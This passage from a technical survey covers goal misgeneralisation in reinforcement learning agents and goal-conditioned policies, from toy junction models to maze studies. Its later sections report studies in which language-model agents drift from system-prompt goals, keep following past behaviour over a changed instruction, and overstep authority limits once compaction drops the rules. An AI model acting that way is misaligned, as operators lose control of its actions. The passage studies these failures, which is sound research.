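The junction can show this with a little algebra. Suppose it now has both a window, through which the agent sees the food, and a lamp that always indicates the correct side in training. The food is equally often on either side. Let $y$ be $+1$ when it is on the right and $-1$ when it is on the left. The lamp reaches the network as a signal of strength $a$ and the sight of the food as a weaker signal of strength $b$. A simple policy with weights $u$ and $w$ turns right with probability $\sigma(uay+wby)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It therefore finds the food with probability

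$$q=\sigma(ua+wb),$$

which is also its expected return. The gradients for the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial u}=a\,q(1-q),\qquad \frac{\partial q}{\partial w}=b\,q(1-q).$$

If both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio $a:b$, and their contributions to the decision, $ua$ and $wb$, grow in the ratio $a^2:b^2$. A lamp signal three times as strong as the sight of the food therefore supplies nine tenths of the decision. If the lamp contradicted the window, an agent that finds the food in 99% of training episodes would follow the lamp about 97.5% of the time. Further training would not change the relative contributions, because both gradients shrink towards zero as $q$ approaches 1 and their ratio stays the same.

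*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account for networks that learn to classify labelled examples. When a network learns one feature faster than the others, it soon classifies the examples with that feature correctly. Those examples then contribute too little to the gradient for the network to learn the other features. In one demonstration, a small shift in the data let a network separate two classes along the horizontal axis alone, and it then ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this. The formal proof covers only classification by a linearised network with two features, but the shrinking factor $q(1-q)$ suggests why something similar should happen in reinforcement learning.

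A network can favour a feature that is easy to learn over one that is more reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label. The classifier relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. A similar bias may arise in CoinRun, where the coin occupies few pixels in a frame and moving right is a good choice almost everywhere in the level.

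These results explain how a network can ignore a visible goal, but they do not predict which proxy it will learn. Researchers have had to find that out by training many agents and comparing them.

### Which colour the agent detects

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in the maze with the yellow line. The game draws each frame at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, so each square in a large maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely in about half and the gem in about 20%.

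Part of the well-known preference for colour therefore came from missing information. As a rough guide, if the two objects vanish independently, an agent with no preference would reach the gem first in about 65% of levels, provided it goes to the visible object when it can see only one and otherwise picks at random. That is well short of 89%, so invisibility probably does not explain the whole result, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek reasonably call the original evidence relatively weak.

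They built a cleaner version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. Training an agent took 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 test levels.

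Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several capable agents had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, so changing its colour had apparently shifted their preference from colour to shape.

This happens because of how a computer stores images. A pixel has separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red values, its green values or both, and all three methods work equally well in training. An agent that relies mainly on green will detect a green line but miss a red one, an agent that relies on red will do the reverse, and both can detect a yellow gem.

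To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choice of channel statistically accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line ($R^2$ = 0.56). In a further experiment, 100 agents learned to find a red line on black, which appears only in the red values. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents also split roughly evenly, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

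Only one of the 512 agents that had learned to find a white line strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. The agents differed only in their random seed, so a designer who trained and tested a handful of them would probably have missed it.

### Preferences that outlast their training

The agents in these experiments trained on a single goal, but Brown and Young studied agents that trained on one goal and then on another. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a small penalty for each step before that. Brown and Young first trained 12 agents on one object each, using three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object, which gave 96 more agents and 108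 in total.

Each test maze contained two objects. An extra colour and two extra shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which form 276 possible pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Agents in the main analysis had trained only in mazes with one object, so nothing in their training determined what they should do when there were two.

Their choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent, in the manner of chess ratings, and assumed that the agent reaches object A before object B with probability

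$$P(A\text{ before }B)=\sigma(s_A-s_B).$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with an irrelevant second object in the maze.

Agents kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, training on red crosses after red diamonds produced a stronger preference for red but only a weak one for crosses. Reversing the order of two such goals could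 change the final preferences considerably.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. The model simulates ten numbers instead of a network with 4.8 million parameters.

The model represents each object by a vector $\phi$ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape, set to 1 for the features the object has and 0 for the rest. Ten changeable numbers $w$ represent the state of the agent's preferences. A fixed matrix $S$ describes how readily the network learns about each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. Together they give the object a value,

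$$v=\phi\cdot Sw.$$

In a maze with one object, the predicted probability that the agent reaches it is $\sigma(v)$. With two objects, the model compares their values with each other and with zero, the value of reaching neither.

To simulate a training stage with goal $g$, the model adjusts $w$ by gradient ascent on

$$J=\sigma(v_g)+\tau\,h(\sigma(v_g)),$$

where $h$ is the entropy, a measure of how random the choice is, and $\tau$ sets how much randomness remains. Without this term, the value of the goal would keep growing for ever. With it, and with $p=\sigma(v_g)$ for the predicted probability of reaching the goal, the gradient is

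$$\nabla_wJ=p\,(1-p)\,(1-\tau v_g)\,S^{T}\phi_g,$$

so learning stops when $v_g$ reaches $1/\tau$. Every adjustment points in the direction $S^T\phi_g$. If the stage starts from $w_0$ and runs to completion, it therefore ends at

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^T\phi_g\rVert^2}\,S^T\phi_g.$$

The next stage starts from this $w$. The numerator is the gap between the goal's current value and the value at which learning stops. If the first stage has already made red valuable, a red cross starts with a smaller gap, which leaves less to learn about crosses.

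The fitted parameters make it possible to calculate the size of this effect. Setting the initial preferences to zero for simplicity gives these values:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

After the second stage, the agent in the last row values a red cross at 1.43, the same as the agent in the first row. The model predicts that both will behave the same way in a maze with only a red cross. If a blue cross and a red diamond appear together, it predicts that they will choose differently, because one agent's value comes mostly from the shape and the other's mostly from the colour.

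Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, to make the simulated preferences match the observed ones. The average prediction error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for predicting equal probabilities for all three outcomes and 0.125 for the best possible model that adds up feature values. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, the model still predicted the two-stage agents fairly well, with an error of 0.185.

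A version that considered only the last goal did clearly worse, at 0.204, so the earlier goal matters. A version that ignored the order of the goals scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Order has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation. Each training sequence had only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that a seed alone can reverse a preference, so the averages over many agents are more reliable than any single agent's result.

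### Shape or colour

Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Crosses had by far the strongest effect of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. One exception was the agent trained only on red diamonds, which preferred red objects to diamonds.

Image resolution may explain part of the difference. Each square of Brown and Young's maze is 16 pixels wide in the agent's input, enough to tell a cross from a ring, while squares in the large mazes of 2022 were only two or three pixels wide. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line when the shapes were clearly visible.

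The choice of colours probably matters more. Yellow overlaps with red in one channel, so a yellow gem matches the old target in both channels the agent could have used, while a red line matches it in only one. Brown and Young's red, green and blue each use a separate channel. The 2022 experiment also tested only one line against one gem, whereas Brown and Young averaged over many shapes and colours. If they had tested only agents trained on red diamonds, they might have concluded that agents prefer colour to shape.

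Research on image classifiers gives no reason to expect a universal answer. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, matched objects by shape instead of colour 68% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) describes a preference for simple cues when colour, shape and size all predict the label equally well. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues trained networks that did about equally well on ordinary images but very differently on images with reversed brightness, which keep the shapes but change the colours. They concluded that such networks have no intrinsic preference for shape. The training data, architecture, starting weights and regularisation all made a difference, and several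 of these also differ between the two maze studies.

### Telling unused information from missing information

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin and a junction agent that cannot see the food may both move skilfully to where the reward used to be. But moving a visible coin changes the pixels that the CoinRun agent's network receives, while moving the food does not change what the junction agent observes before it turns.

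To test whether a policy is goal-blind, a researcher can take two episodes that are identical except for the goal and record the network's activations, the numbers its units compute, just before the agent chooses. The activations are identical in every layer if the policy is goal-blind, but differ at least in the first layers if the goal is in view. The researcher can then copy activations from one episode into the other and check whether the agent's choice changes.

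In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese had appeared anywhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 out of 128 channels whose activations tracked the cheese's position. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze and checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze.

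So information about the cheese's position reached the middle of the network and affected the agent's decisions. In 5,239 mazes where this agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was nearby. The networks trained with the cheese in the corner square, or in the 2-by-2 region around it, did not pursue cheese outside the corner region. The swapping experiment therefore shows that an agent can use information about its target in some mazes and ignore it in others, but not how much of that information remains in a network that never pursues a distant target.

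Swapping activations may change nothing in such a network, just as it would in a goal-blind policy, but retraining can distinguish the two cases. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko and Izmailov, 2022) found that image classifiers that relied on misleading features, such as the background, had often learned the relevant features too but gave them too little weight. Retraining only the last layer corrected this. If the same procedure makes a CoinRun agent pursue the coin, information about the coin was already available near the network's output. If it fails, the earlier layers may have discarded that information, and the researcher has to retrain the whole network.

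The retraining episodes need balanced goals. When the food is on the left and right equally often, a junction agent that always turns left can improve only if it has a window to learn from. If the food were usually on the right, an agent without a window would also improve by learning to turn right every time.

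## Giving the agent its goal as an input

An agent without a window can still find the food on either side if someone tells it where the food is. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes this information as its context input $c$, so a single network can serve many goals. According to the programme of the NeurIPS workshop *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023), users can specify an outcome with a single observation instead of writing a reward function.

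### How the goal reaches the action

The simplest context input is a label, usually a list of numbers with a 1 in the position of the chosen goal and 0 everywhere else. The network's first layer can combine it with the observation like this:

$$h=f(Wo+Uc+b).$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are tables of adjustable weights, $b$ is a constant and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. If $c$ is the label for goal $k$, then $Uc$ is column $k$ of $U$. The label therefore adds a fixed amount to each unit's input, and the amount depends on the goal.

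Goals given as sentences or pictures need more processing. AIhub's *Goal representations for instruction following* (2023) describes GRIF, a robot control system with one encoder for instructions, another for images of the finished task, and a policy network that acts on their output. Most people find it easier to describe a task than to supply a picture of the finished result, since they would usually have to do the task first to take one. Pictures are more convenient for training because the last frame of any recorded attempt can serve as its goal image, so nobody has to write a description.

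The goal also has to change how the network responds to the scene. Suppose a red and a blue object lie at the two ends of the junction and swap places between episodes. Let $s$ be $+1$ when the red one is on the right and $-1$ when it is on the left, and let $g$ be $+1$ when the goal is red and $-1$ when it is blue. The agent should turn right exactly when $sg=+1$. A policy that only adds the two inputs, turning right when $ws+ug+b>0$, cannot do this, because the two right-turn cases together require $b>0$ and the two left-turn cases together require $b\le 0$. One hidden layer is enough, because its units can respond to combinations of goal and scene.

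### When training forces the network to use it

Now take the original junction with no window, the food on either side equally often, and a lamp in view. The designers supply a label $c$ that is always correct, $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left. Let $y$ be the food's side and $x$ the lamp's colour, coded the same way. The simple policy from the example with a lamp and a window now turns right with probability $\sigma(uc+wx)$. If both weights start at zero, the average gradients at the start are

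$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial u}=\tfrac14\,\mathbb E[yc],\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w}=\tfrac14\,\mathbb E[yx].$$

If the lamp's colour is unrelated to the food, the gradient is $\tfrac14$ for the label's weight and zero for the lamp's, so training strengthens the label's weight and leaves the lamp's at zero. If the lamp always agrees with the label, the two weights grow together, as the weights for the lamp and the window did.

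The table shows three possible training sets of four episodes each, with the number of episodes in which three simple policies find the food.

| Training set | Label | Lamp | Food | Follow the label | Follow the lamp | Always left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label never varies | L, L, L, L | red, green, red, green | L, L, L, L | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Label always agrees with the lamp | L, R, L, R | red, green, red, green | L, R, L, R | 4 | 4 | 2 |
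| Label varies independently of the lamp | L, L, R, R | red, green, red, green | L, L, R, R | 4 | 2 | 2 |

An agent loses reward by ignoring the label only in the last row. In the other two rows, the label is accurate in every episode, but some policy that never uses it also earns full reward. Which policy the agent learns then depends on how easily the network can extract each feature, as it did for the coin.

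A designer can easily produce the first row by accident. "Find the food" accurately describes the designers' goal in every episode at the junction, so a designer might reasonably give the agent that sentence. But the sentence never varies, so it has the same effect as the constant $b$. A context input can help only if it specifies "left" or "right", which requires someone to know the correct direction.

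### Goals that the label leaves open

A label can also specify only part of what the designers want. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) built a simple environment in which explicit conditioning could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. They tentatively attribute this to *implicit goal conditioning*, in which subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues.

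A small model shows how this could produce a mixture. Suppose two goals A and B earned the same reward in training, so the agent values them about equally, and the network has kept a slight sensitivity $k$ to some irrelevant feature $x$, such as the shade of a wall. It pursues A with probability

$$P(A)=\sigma(v_A-v_B+kx).$$

If $v_A=v_B$, $k=3$ and $x$ is $+1$ in half the scenes and $-1$ in the other half, the agent pursues A in 95% of scenes with one shade and 5% with the other. A researcher who counted only the totals would find an even split and might conclude that the agent chose at random. When one goal is clearly more valuable, the agent's sensitivity to shade hardly affects its choice, so nobody would notice it in training.

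The wall's shade affects which goal the agent pursues, but it is not a goal signal, because it carries no information about the intended goal. Researchers can look for such features by running the agent repeatedly in the same scene. If the agent nearly always makes the same choice in a given scene, but its choice varies between scenes, something in the scene determines the choice, and changing one feature at a time should show what it is.

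Dorn and colleagues' result is suggestive but not conclusive. They call their account an attempt, and the workshop where they presented it limited accepted reports to four pages. The colour channels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek identified and the training histories that Brown and Young used make such choices easier to explain. The agents in those two studies received no label, so neither study shows whether a label for one goal makes an agent less sensitive to stray features when it chooses among the others.

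### Describing the goal in words

A more detailed description might rule out goals that a coarse label leaves open. Starace explored this idea in a 2023 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the thesis uses goal-conditioned reinforcement learning with task descriptions in ordinary language to influence the agent's inductive bias. The code adapts BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, and the demonstrations include "go to the key" and "turn on the light bulb".

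Starace treats goal misgeneralisation as a result of *causal confusion*, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies a cause for the cause. This is more likely when the accompanying feature is easier to learn than the cause. Researchers can intervene on the data to find the real cause, make the training data more varied, or specify the task more fully. Starace chose the third approach, partly because more varied data will not necessarily break a correlation that nobody has noticed.

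The argument for language uses entropy $H$, a measure of how unpredictable something is. A requester has some notion $N$ of the task and can express it as a reward, $N_R$, or as a sentence, $N_L$. Starace expects rewards to compress the notion more than sentences do:

$$H(N_R)<H(N_L)\le H(N).$$

The more briefly a goal is described, the more tasks the description may fit. In CoinRun, the training rewards leave open whether the agent should get the coin or reach the end of the level. Telling it either "get the coin" or "go to the end of the level" would settle this.

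The inequality does not quite support the argument, because entropy measures how much the expressions vary, and some of that variation may have nothing to do with the task. Starace allows one notion to have many expressions, so a requester who chooses among synonyms at random raises $H(N_L)$ without telling the agent anything more. The relevant quantity is the mutual information $H(N)-H(N\mid N_L)$, which measures how much the sentence reduces uncertainty about the notion.

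As in the first row of the table, a CoinRun agent that receives "get the coin" in every training episode can ignore the instruction. Language can still help if the instructions vary, or if earlier training on other data has taught the network that "coin" refers to coins.

Starace's definition of goal misgeneralisation is useful even if the argument about entropy is incomplete. It applies to agents that receive a task as input. Let $M_c$ measure success at task $c$, and let $\pi_{c_1}$ be the policy when the instruction is $c_1$. The agent misgeneralises if, for some other task $c_2$,

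$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_2}]>\mathbb E_{\pi_{c_1}}[M_{c_1}].$$

In other words, an agent told to do one thing is better at achieving another. This is easy to test if the two measures are comparable and the agent does not achieve $c_2$ merely on the way to $c_1$. For example, an agent told to fetch a ball may have to pass the key every time to get to the ball.

Starace did not publish the thesis as a paper. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite it as a complementary approach, but their method changes the situations the agent trains in rather than how the designers describe the task.

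### How a context input fails

An agent may ignore its context input, receive none, receive one that it never encountered in training, or receive one that is wrong.

Researchers can test whether an agent ignores its goal label by changing only the label. If the agent behaves the same under "left" and "right", the label has no effect, however well the agent performs. Testing only with correct labels in familiar scenes would not show this, because the agent may be behaving correctly there by following the lamp.

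A missing input can have odd effects. Suppose the food is on the left in 90% of training episodes, and the policy turns right with probability $\sigma(uc+b)$, where the label $c$ is always correct. Its expected return is

$$J=0.9\,\sigma(u-b)+0.1\,\sigma(u+b).$$

As training makes $u$ large, the constant $b$ settles where the gradients from the two kinds of episode cancel, which is where $0.9e^{b}=0.1e^{-b}$, so $b=-\tfrac12\ln 9\approx-1.1$. If a fault in deployment then replaces the label with 0, the agent turns left with probability $\sigma(1.1)\approx0.75$. If the food is still on the left in 90% of episodes, the agent earns 0.7 on average, less than the 0.9 it would get by always turning left. Training never penalised this behaviour, because the label was never blank. Designers can blank the label in some training episodes so that the agent learns the best goal-blind policy for those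 episodes, but it will still be unable to observe its goal whenever the label is missing.

When the label is new, the network's response may be arbitrary. If the corridor gains a third arm whose label was always 0 in training, the corresponding column of $U$ never received a gradient and still holds its random starting values. Sentences can generalise better, because a new instruction may combine familiar words, and an encoder that has learned from other text and images may place it near instructions the policy already follows. GRIF uses vision-language data for this reason. This helps only to the extent that the instructions the encoder places close together are ones the designers consider similar.

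A wrong label is dangerous because training on correct labels rewards the agent for always following them. An agent that has learned to follow the label will go left when the label is "left", even if someone typed it by mistake. The agent has interpreted its instructions correctly, and the error lies with whoever supplied them.

Even accurate labels can mislead an agent. Malenica and Murphy (2023), in *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL*, show that goal-conditioned algorithms can learn poor policies when the training data have certain causal structures. They are particularly concerned about settings such as healthcare, where an unrecorded factor may have influenced both the action and the outcome. Suppose that, at the junction, a person who could see the food made the training recordings, and the designers correctly labelled every walk "found the food". An agent without a window learns to imitate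 the walks with that label. It turns left 90% of the time, as the person did, but it can't see where the food is when it chooses, so it finds the food less often than if it always turned left.

### A prompt is a context input

A language model agent usually receives its goal in words. Its developers or operators write a *system prompt*, a block of instructions at the start of the model's input, or *context*. Messages, tool results and the model's own earlier actions follow. The network's weights stay fixed, so any information the agent has about its current task beyond its general training must come from the context.

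Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how well such agents keep to a goal that remains visible to them. The researchers define *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to depart from its original instructions over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund, and a system prompt told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, each suited to one of the goals, so that an agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

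The main score compares an agent under pressure with the same agent in a calm baseline run. If $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks suited to its assigned goal, drift through actions is

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{test}}).$$

In one set of tests, emails and news articles urged the agent towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch. With a system prompt that simply stated the goal of maximising profits, drift scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models in the test, scored above 0.9. A firmer prompt that included the words "your one and only goal is to maximize profits" reduced drift significantly in every model. Messages that appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest were more effective than blunt demands.

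In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits temporarily in order to reduce emissions later, and then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools for trading, showed no drift through actions in 240 such runs, and kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It drifted slightly through inaction in the hardest conditions, when it failed to sell all the stocks it had bought during the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All four models drifted to some extent, and they tended to drift more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

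The switch resembles the difference between the second and third rows of the table. While the goal stays the same, an agent that repeats its earlier trades does as well as one that follows the prompt. After the switch, repeating them is wrong, so only then can the test distinguish the two. Two further experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that drift comes from imitating earlier behaviour rather than from distance to the prompt. When they replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the system prompt just as far back, most drift scores fell. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with meaningless text, drift increased with the number of these responses. However, most of the correlations behind the second result were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

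Models released later in 2025 did much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran it with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. All of them showed essentially no drift under 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the history of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Several others recognised the right goal but did not fully act on it, often putting new money into the right stocks without selling the wrong ones.

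In another of their experiments, an agent pursued profits for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for lower emissions, leaving its history intact and not announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits, following their own past behaviour over the new instruction. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

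They may nevertheless have understood it. A model may reasonably treat a long record of profitable trading as evidence of what its operators want, particularly if it cannot tell that the prompt has changed. General obedience to system prompts does not explain the results either. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B usually followed the prompt, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Inherited drift was much weaker in a second environment, where agents ranked patients in an emergency room queue. Menon and colleagues suggest that this task may have been easier because it required only sorting a queue.

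Drift can also level off as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that this happened in both synthetic and realistic conversations, and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. In a simple model where each turn removes a fraction $r$ of the existing drift and adds an amount $e$, drift settles at $e/r$. A reminder that increases $r$ or reduces $e$ lowers that level without eliminating drift.

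### When shortening the context removes part of the goal

In the trading experiments, the assigned goal stayed in the agent's input. Agents on longer tasks may lose it, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual way of handling this limit, *context compaction*. The agent summarises its history or selects part of it, and the model then receives only the shortened version.

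Some of what the agent knew about its goal can disappear in the process. *KVMem* (2026) makes the point with two different histories, $H_1$ and $H_2$, that lead to the same compacted text:

$$H_1\ne H_2,\qquad C(H_1)=C(H_2).$$

Suppose that in $H_1$ the user said not to delete any emails without asking, and in $H_2$ the user gave permission. If the summary includes only that the agent is tidying the inbox, the model receives the same input in both cases, with nothing to indicate which rule applies. The agent has then become goal-blind about deletion during the task, unless it can look up the instruction elsewhere. Such collisions are generally unavoidable because a $k$-bit summary can take only $2^k$ values, and there are usually far more possible histories. A good summary merges histories that call for the same behaviour, but the summariser has to predict which differences will matter later.

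In practice, summaries preserve the task better than its limits. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran several models inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. One benchmark asked the agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it could run but not read. The opening message prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping the original or deriving the new version from it. On average, the summary was missing about one of these three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

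This could easily go unnoticed in ordinary test scores. Salle and colleagues found that triggering compaction earlier or later made little difference to task scores for the two models with million-token context windows that compacted regularly. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, was an exception on one benchmark, where its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 with the earliest compaction. The agents could reread their own files to recover their progress and much of what they were building, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real users' coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

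In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed rules to see what agents would do without them. They gave five models legitimate tasks in simulated workplaces and varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary left out the limits on the agent's authority, and whether the agent had an opportunity to overstep them. The agents always had a permitted way to do the task. When the summary omitted the limits and the agents had an opportunity to overstep them, they took unauthorised actions in 55% of runs. Neither the omission nor the opportunity had much effect without the other. In ten further domains the rate was 62%, and it fell to zero when the researchers restored the original limits.

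A further comparison separated the effect of summarising from the effect of losing the rules. Agents never overstepped the limits in 100 runs with a summary that kept them, but did so in 87 of 100 runs with a summary that omitted them. The researchers made sure that the rules were missing and that the agent could break them, so this rate does not estimate how often deployed agents break rules. Salle and colleagues' results are a better guide to how often summaries lose rules without such intervention.

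Missing information does not fully explain the unauthorised actions either. Ying and colleagues counted a request for the operator's approval as a safe outcome, so an agent without information about its limits could have asked. An agent is more likely to ask if its context indicates that something may be missing. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a comparison of compaction methods for coding agents, notes that the methods differ in how much they tell the agent about its own compacted state. The coding tool Pi begins every shortened context by stating that what follows is a summary of earlier conversation. The same study points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in another voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

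Designers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the original instructions word for word and compacting only the rest. This works for rules written before the task begins. A rule a user adds halfway through is harder to protect, because something has to recognise it as a rule before the next compaction, and most current agents rely on the model that writes the summary to do this.

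## Memory: inferring the goal from what has happened so far

An agent without a window, lamp or label can still work out where the food is if it can try more than once. Suppose the junction agent now makes five visits in each episode, and the food stays on the same side throughout. After each visit, the agent's inputs include the arm it chose and the reward it earned. An unrewarded trip to the left arm means the food is on the right, and a recurrent policy can retain that information for the next visit.

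### What remembering is worth

A policy that goes left first and switches if unrewarded finds the food on all five visits when it is on the left, and on four when it is on the right. If the food is on the left in a share $p$ of episodes and the agent makes $n$ visits, the expected returns are

$$J_{\text{switch}}=n-(1-p),\qquad J_{\text{left}}=np.$$

Switching is therefore worth $(n-1)(1-p)$ more than always turning left. With five visits, this gives:

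| Food on the left | Always left | Go left, switch if unrewarded | Advantage of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of episodes | 4.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 10% of episodes | 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 99% of episodes | 4.95 | 4.99 | 0.04 |
| 1% of episodes | 0.05 | 4.01 | 3.96 |

If an agent trains with the food on the left in 90% of episodes and deployment reverses the frequencies, the switching policy earns 4.1, while "always left" earns 0.5. Memory limits the loss from a wrong first guess to one visit, but it does not improve the first guess, which is now wrong in 90% of episodes. Going right first would earn 4.9, so the switching policy's regret of 0.9 is made up of a shortfall of 0.8 and an irreducible regret of 0.1. These amounts are the same as for "always left" when the agent had a single visit.

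The agent has to learn to switch before any of this helps, and training may give it little reason to. With the food on the left in 99% of training episodes, switching adds only 0.04 to a return of almost 5, although it would add 3.96 if the frequencies reversed. Suppose that after an unrewarded first visit the agent turns right with probability $r=\sigma(w)$ on each of the remaining visits. Its expected return and the gradient are then

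$$J=np+(n-1)(1-p)\,r,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w}=(n-1)(1-p)\,r(1-r).$$

Moving from 90% to 99% makes the gradient ten times smaller. The factor $r(1-r)$ shrinks it further for an agent that has already settled into going left, because that agent rarely tries the other arm. If $r$ is 0.01, the gradient at 99% is about 0.0004.

The experiments in *Learning Not to Learn* (2020) produced agents with memory that applied one fixed rule to every task instead of adapting. The study examined the influence of three features, including the range of tasks an agent might meet. At the five-visit junction, switching is at least slightly better as long as the food is sometimes on the right, so an agent that doesn't learn to switch was not trained well enough, although an agent that loses 0.04 looks very well trained.

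### A network that learns while its weights stay fixed

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained recurrent networks to make this kind of inference in general. At each step, the network receives the current observation $o_t$, its previous action $a_{t-1}$, the reward $r_{t-1}$ that followed, and a flag $d_{t-1}$ that marks the end of a run. It updates its internal state and chooses an action:

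$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},o_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1},d_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

The network keeps its internal state between runs while the task stays the same, and resets it when a new task begins. Duan and colleagues call each run an episode and all the runs on one task a trial, so one of their trials corresponds to a five-visit episode at the junction.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights over many tasks to raise the total reward of a series. Within a series, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts quickly by changing its internal state. Because training counts the reward from the whole series, it can favour a choice that earns nothing now but improves later choices.

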